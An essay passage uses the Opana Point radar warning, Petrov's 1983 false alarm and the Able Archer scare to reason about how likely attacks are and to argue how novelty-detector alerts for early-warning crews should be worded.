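
### Opana Point, 1941

Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the radar crew at Opana Point in Hawaii worked through two of the three readings within minutes. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, Lockard, then a private, described an echo so large that it resembled the radar's outgoing pulse. He first suspected the equipment, which was the equivalent of "ignore the classifier". He checked the set, found nothing wrong and decided that the echo was "a flight of some sort". He thought it was unusual enough to report, partly because he had seen little else that morning.

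By then it was past seven o'clock, when the crew's shift was due to end, and the headquarters staff who plotted radar reports had gone to breakfast. The switchboard operator found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, the only officer there. Lockard told him the group's direction and distance, and said it looked unusually large. Lockard remembered Tyler's answer as "O. K.", and the radar crew argued with him as far as they "thought was reasonably safe".

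In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, taken soon after the attack, Tyler said he had seen the plotting board in operation only once before and had very little idea of his duties. The aircraft plots he had noticed earlier that morning looked to him "like the usual thing". He had also heard a radio station on his way to work and took it as a sign that American B-17 bombers were coming in. He thought for a moment and told the crew not to worry about it.

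Lockard had operated this kind of radar since about August, so he knew what was normal, but Tyler didn't and couldn't have learned it from the message he received. "A large number of aircraft" could describe any busy morning. "The largest echo since we started in August" would have let Tyler use some of Lockard's experience without needing any of his own.

That record would still have been limited evidence. Suppose Lockard had watched the screen for 100 days and the ordinary traffic hadn't changed. The largest echo from that traffic had a 1 in 100 chance of coming on the last day, so the record alone could multiply the odds of an attack by at most 100. If Tyler had put the odds at 1 in 10,000 that morning, he should have raised them to about 1 in 100. Even a 1% chance of an air raid would surely have justified a phone call to a superior.

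An estimate of the group's size could have helped Tyler more than knowing that the size was a record. B-17s were due that morning, but only about a dozen. The echo came from the first wave of 183 Japanese aircraft, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, though the operators knew only that the group was large. Even a rough estimate such as "far more than 20" would have been evidence against Tyler's explanation that the echo came from the B-17s.

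According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, the radar detected the aircraft at 7:02 and the attack began at 7:50. Tyler thought the call came at about 7:20, which would have left half an hour to act on it. A missile crew might have only a minute or two for the same conversation.

War on the Rocks uses Opana to argue that operators tend to find harmless explanations for events they consider very improbable. That fits Tyler better than Lockard, who thought of a harmless explanation but rejected it. Tyler's judgment was understandable given what he knew. The plots earlier that morning had looked routine to him, and the centre had no staff yet to identify aircraft. According to the National Park Service, he later said that some of those plots could have been Japanese scout planes.

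### Petrov and the wrong kind of surprise

In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that his screen rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that the target had passed 28 or 29 checks. The display changed from "launch" to "missile strike" as the number of reported missiles rose to five. Petrov found the result suspiciously clear, because he wasn't sure that a real target could have passed every check under those conditions. Another group of operators told him they had seen no missiles, but under the rules he was supposed to rely on the computer. He reported a malfunction anyway, although thirty years later he put the odds that the alert was real at 50–50.

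The checks were weaker evidence than one might expect from so many. If they all used data from the same satellite, whatever made one wrong could have made the rest wrong. The single report from the other operators came from a separate source, so it may have been worth more than several of the checks.

Petrov's other reason was that five missiles were too few for a real attack. As a rough calculation, suppose he thought that 2% of American attacks would begin with about five missiles, and that 20% of serious system faults would produce a report of that size. A report of five missiles would then divide the odds of an attack by ten.

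Petrov's alert differed from a quiet night, which suggested an attack, but also from the attack he expected, which suggested an error. A novelty detector trained on ordinary launches and simulated mass raids might flag five missiles because they matched neither. It would raise the same flag for an input too large to be ordinary as for one too small to match the simulations, although the first would suggest an attack and the second an error. A crew would need to know which comparison had failed before concluding anything about an attack.

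Petrov had a better idea than most duty officers of how likely the warning system was to produce a fault. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department that worked on the system's algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning its software. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. But his estimate of what an attack would look like rested on theory, as anyone's would have.

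A more specific flag could have targeted the probable cause of the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana set off the alert. It was close to the autumn equinox, and the satellite, the base and the Sun were almost exactly in line. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight, but at high altitude the clouds acted as mirrors. A detector that used only brightness might not have flagged the reflections as novel, because they resembled missile exhaust. One that also tracked the Sun's position could have flagged the alignment, because the system was less than a year old and had probably recorded few like it.

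A flag reading "The Sun is directly behind the missile field" would have given Petrov a specific reason to distrust the satellite. "Unusual input" would also have been true, but he could have taken it as a sign of war. Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union apparently dealt with the problem the next year by adding a satellite with a different view, so that at least one satellite would always be free of reflections. Later hardware and software changes also filtered out such events, and by 2000 Russia had what they call "an enviable database of natural phenomena".

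### RYaN and Able Archer

In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise nuclear missile attack, which it called RYaN, from the Russian initials. Popular accounts often describe RYaN as a search for departures from peacetime routine. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review declassified in 2015, describes two efforts connected with the name.

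One was a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security service, began using in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and calculated a score for the Soviet Union. The experts considered 60 safe and 40 a critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

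The model had a score and a threshold, like a novelty detector, but it measured relative strength rather than novelty. The KGB assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. A score of 39 would have meant, at most, that an attack had become more tempting, and would not have been evidence that anyone was preparing one.

In the other effort, which came closer to the popular description, Moscow urgently ordered its intelligence officers abroad to collect political and military signs that the West was preparing an attack. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the release of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise included new release procedures, and some participants mistakenly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes". According to the National Security Archive, these variations matched official Soviet indicators of preparations for a nuclear attack.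 The advisory board adds that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

Soviet officers who noticed these changes were therefore right that something unusual was happening. Some may have concluded that it could be an attack, and the Soviet Union put its air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. But an exercise that imitates preparations for nuclear war will show many of the same signs as real preparations. Suppose 90% of real preparations would match a given indicator, and so would 80% of realistic exercises. A match would then multiply the odds that the preparations are real, rather than part of an exercise, by only about 1.1. The same match would look like much stronger evidence to an analyst who compared it with an ordinary week, when matches might be rare.

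A long list of indicators makes false alarms more likely. If 100 independent indicators each have a 1% chance of a match in an ordinary week, the chance of at least one match is about 63%. The headquarters that drew up the list would receive alarming reports most weeks.

It is still unclear how close this came to causing a war. The National Security Archive (2015) notes that policymakers and historians have disagreed vehemently about how real the Soviet fear was. The advisory board thought the fear was genuine, but couldn't tell how much the computer model influenced Soviet leaders and found no sign of a connection with military plans.

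In the board's view, American analysts made roughly the opposite mistake. They saw anomalous Soviet behaviour, decided it was mostly propaganda, and explained away the facts that didn't fit. People in both countries had noticed real departures from the usual pattern, but that did little to show them what the departures meant.

### Deciding what to do at 1%

The board recommended that analysts give every major explanation two weights, one for how likely it is and one for how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The same approach suits a flag, because a crew doesn't have to believe that an attack is under way before doing something about it. If p is the probability of an attack, a precaution is worth taking when

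p × benefit if the attack is real > (1 − p) × cost if it isn't

Suppose a call to another command post takes 1 unit of effort in a false alarm and is worth 1,000 units in a real attack. The call makes sense whenever the probability of a real attack is above about 0.1%. With the invented flag and its verdict of "large raid", the probability is 0.8%, so the crew should call. With a flag alone, it is only 0.001%, so the crew should look at the tracks if it has time and otherwise carry on. A step that would do as much harm in a false alarm as good in a real attack is justified only above 50%. Launching nuclear weapons would surely do far more harm in a false alarm than good in a real attack, so it would need a probability well above 50%.

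Precautions that the other side can see may add to the danger. If one country puts bombers on alert because of a strange reading, the other country's analysts get a strange reading too. The board credits the officers who ran Able Archer with reducing the danger by doing nothing when parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. It adds that they acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what such changes might mean.

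A good first response to a flag is a quick, easy check that outsiders can't see, such as comparing satellite data with radar or finding out whether an exercise is under way. Crews could agree beforehand on which checks to make and how long to spend on them.

### What the message should contain

A light that comes on when the novelty score passes a threshold would give the crew almost none of the information it needs. In the earlier example, 11 launches in ten minutes and 200 launches would turn on the same light. With separate flags for each stage of processing, the message for a large raid might read:

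> Raid size is flagged. There were 180 tracks on intercontinental paths in ten minutes, compared with a maximum of 2 in live data and a range of 40 to 900 in simulated attacks. This feature had not been flagged in the previous five years. The classifier's output is "large raid", and all sensors are reporting. Detection is not flagged, but missile type is flagged on 20 tracks.

The crew can use the stage to decide where to look first, for example at the sensors if the flag comes from detection. Naming the feature and its value lets people apply knowledge that isn't in the software. Petrov could have used the position of the Sun, and Tyler the size of the echo. The message should compare the input separately with simulated attacks and with live data, since it can resemble one but not the other. In this case, 180 tracks is far outside anything recorded but well within the simulations, which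 makes the verdict "large raid" more believable than it would be for an input that matched neither.

A detector that uses a neural network's internal features may compute a high novelty score from hundreds of numbers that don't correspond to anything an operator would recognise. The message should then give the cause as unknown, because a made-up explanation could lead the crew to check the wrong thing. This problem is also a reason to prefer measured features such as launch counts where engineers have the choice.

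The frequency gives a newcomer the baseline that Tyler was missing, and it also limits how strongly a flag can point to an attack. If a feature has caused 100 flags in 10,000 ordinary events, a flag on it can multiply the odds of an attack by roughly 100 at most. The message should include the period as well as the count, because even "none in five years" is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. Flags also tend to come in bursts when a sensor fails, so engineers should count each burst as one episode.

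The display should show the classifier's verdict next to the flag, with the classifier's record on similar inputs if there is one. For a large raid, that record could come only from simulations, and the display should label it as simulated. The display should not show a single "probability of attack", because that number would depend on an unmeasured detection power and on somebody's guess about the political situation.

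Crews also need a way to check the message. In the fictional story by Falcone and colleagues, the sergeant used to compare each alert with the sensor's settings and raw output, until a new machine-learning system cut off his access to the raw data. A link from the flag to the tracks that caused it would restore part of that routine. Because he has less than two minutes, the stage, the feature and the verdict should come first, with the rest available on request.

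The flag should say "Not tested on inputs like this" rather than "Verdict unreliable." "Verdict unreliable" would be a claim about the classifier's accuracy on that input, which nobody has measured. The accurate wording takes about as long to read.
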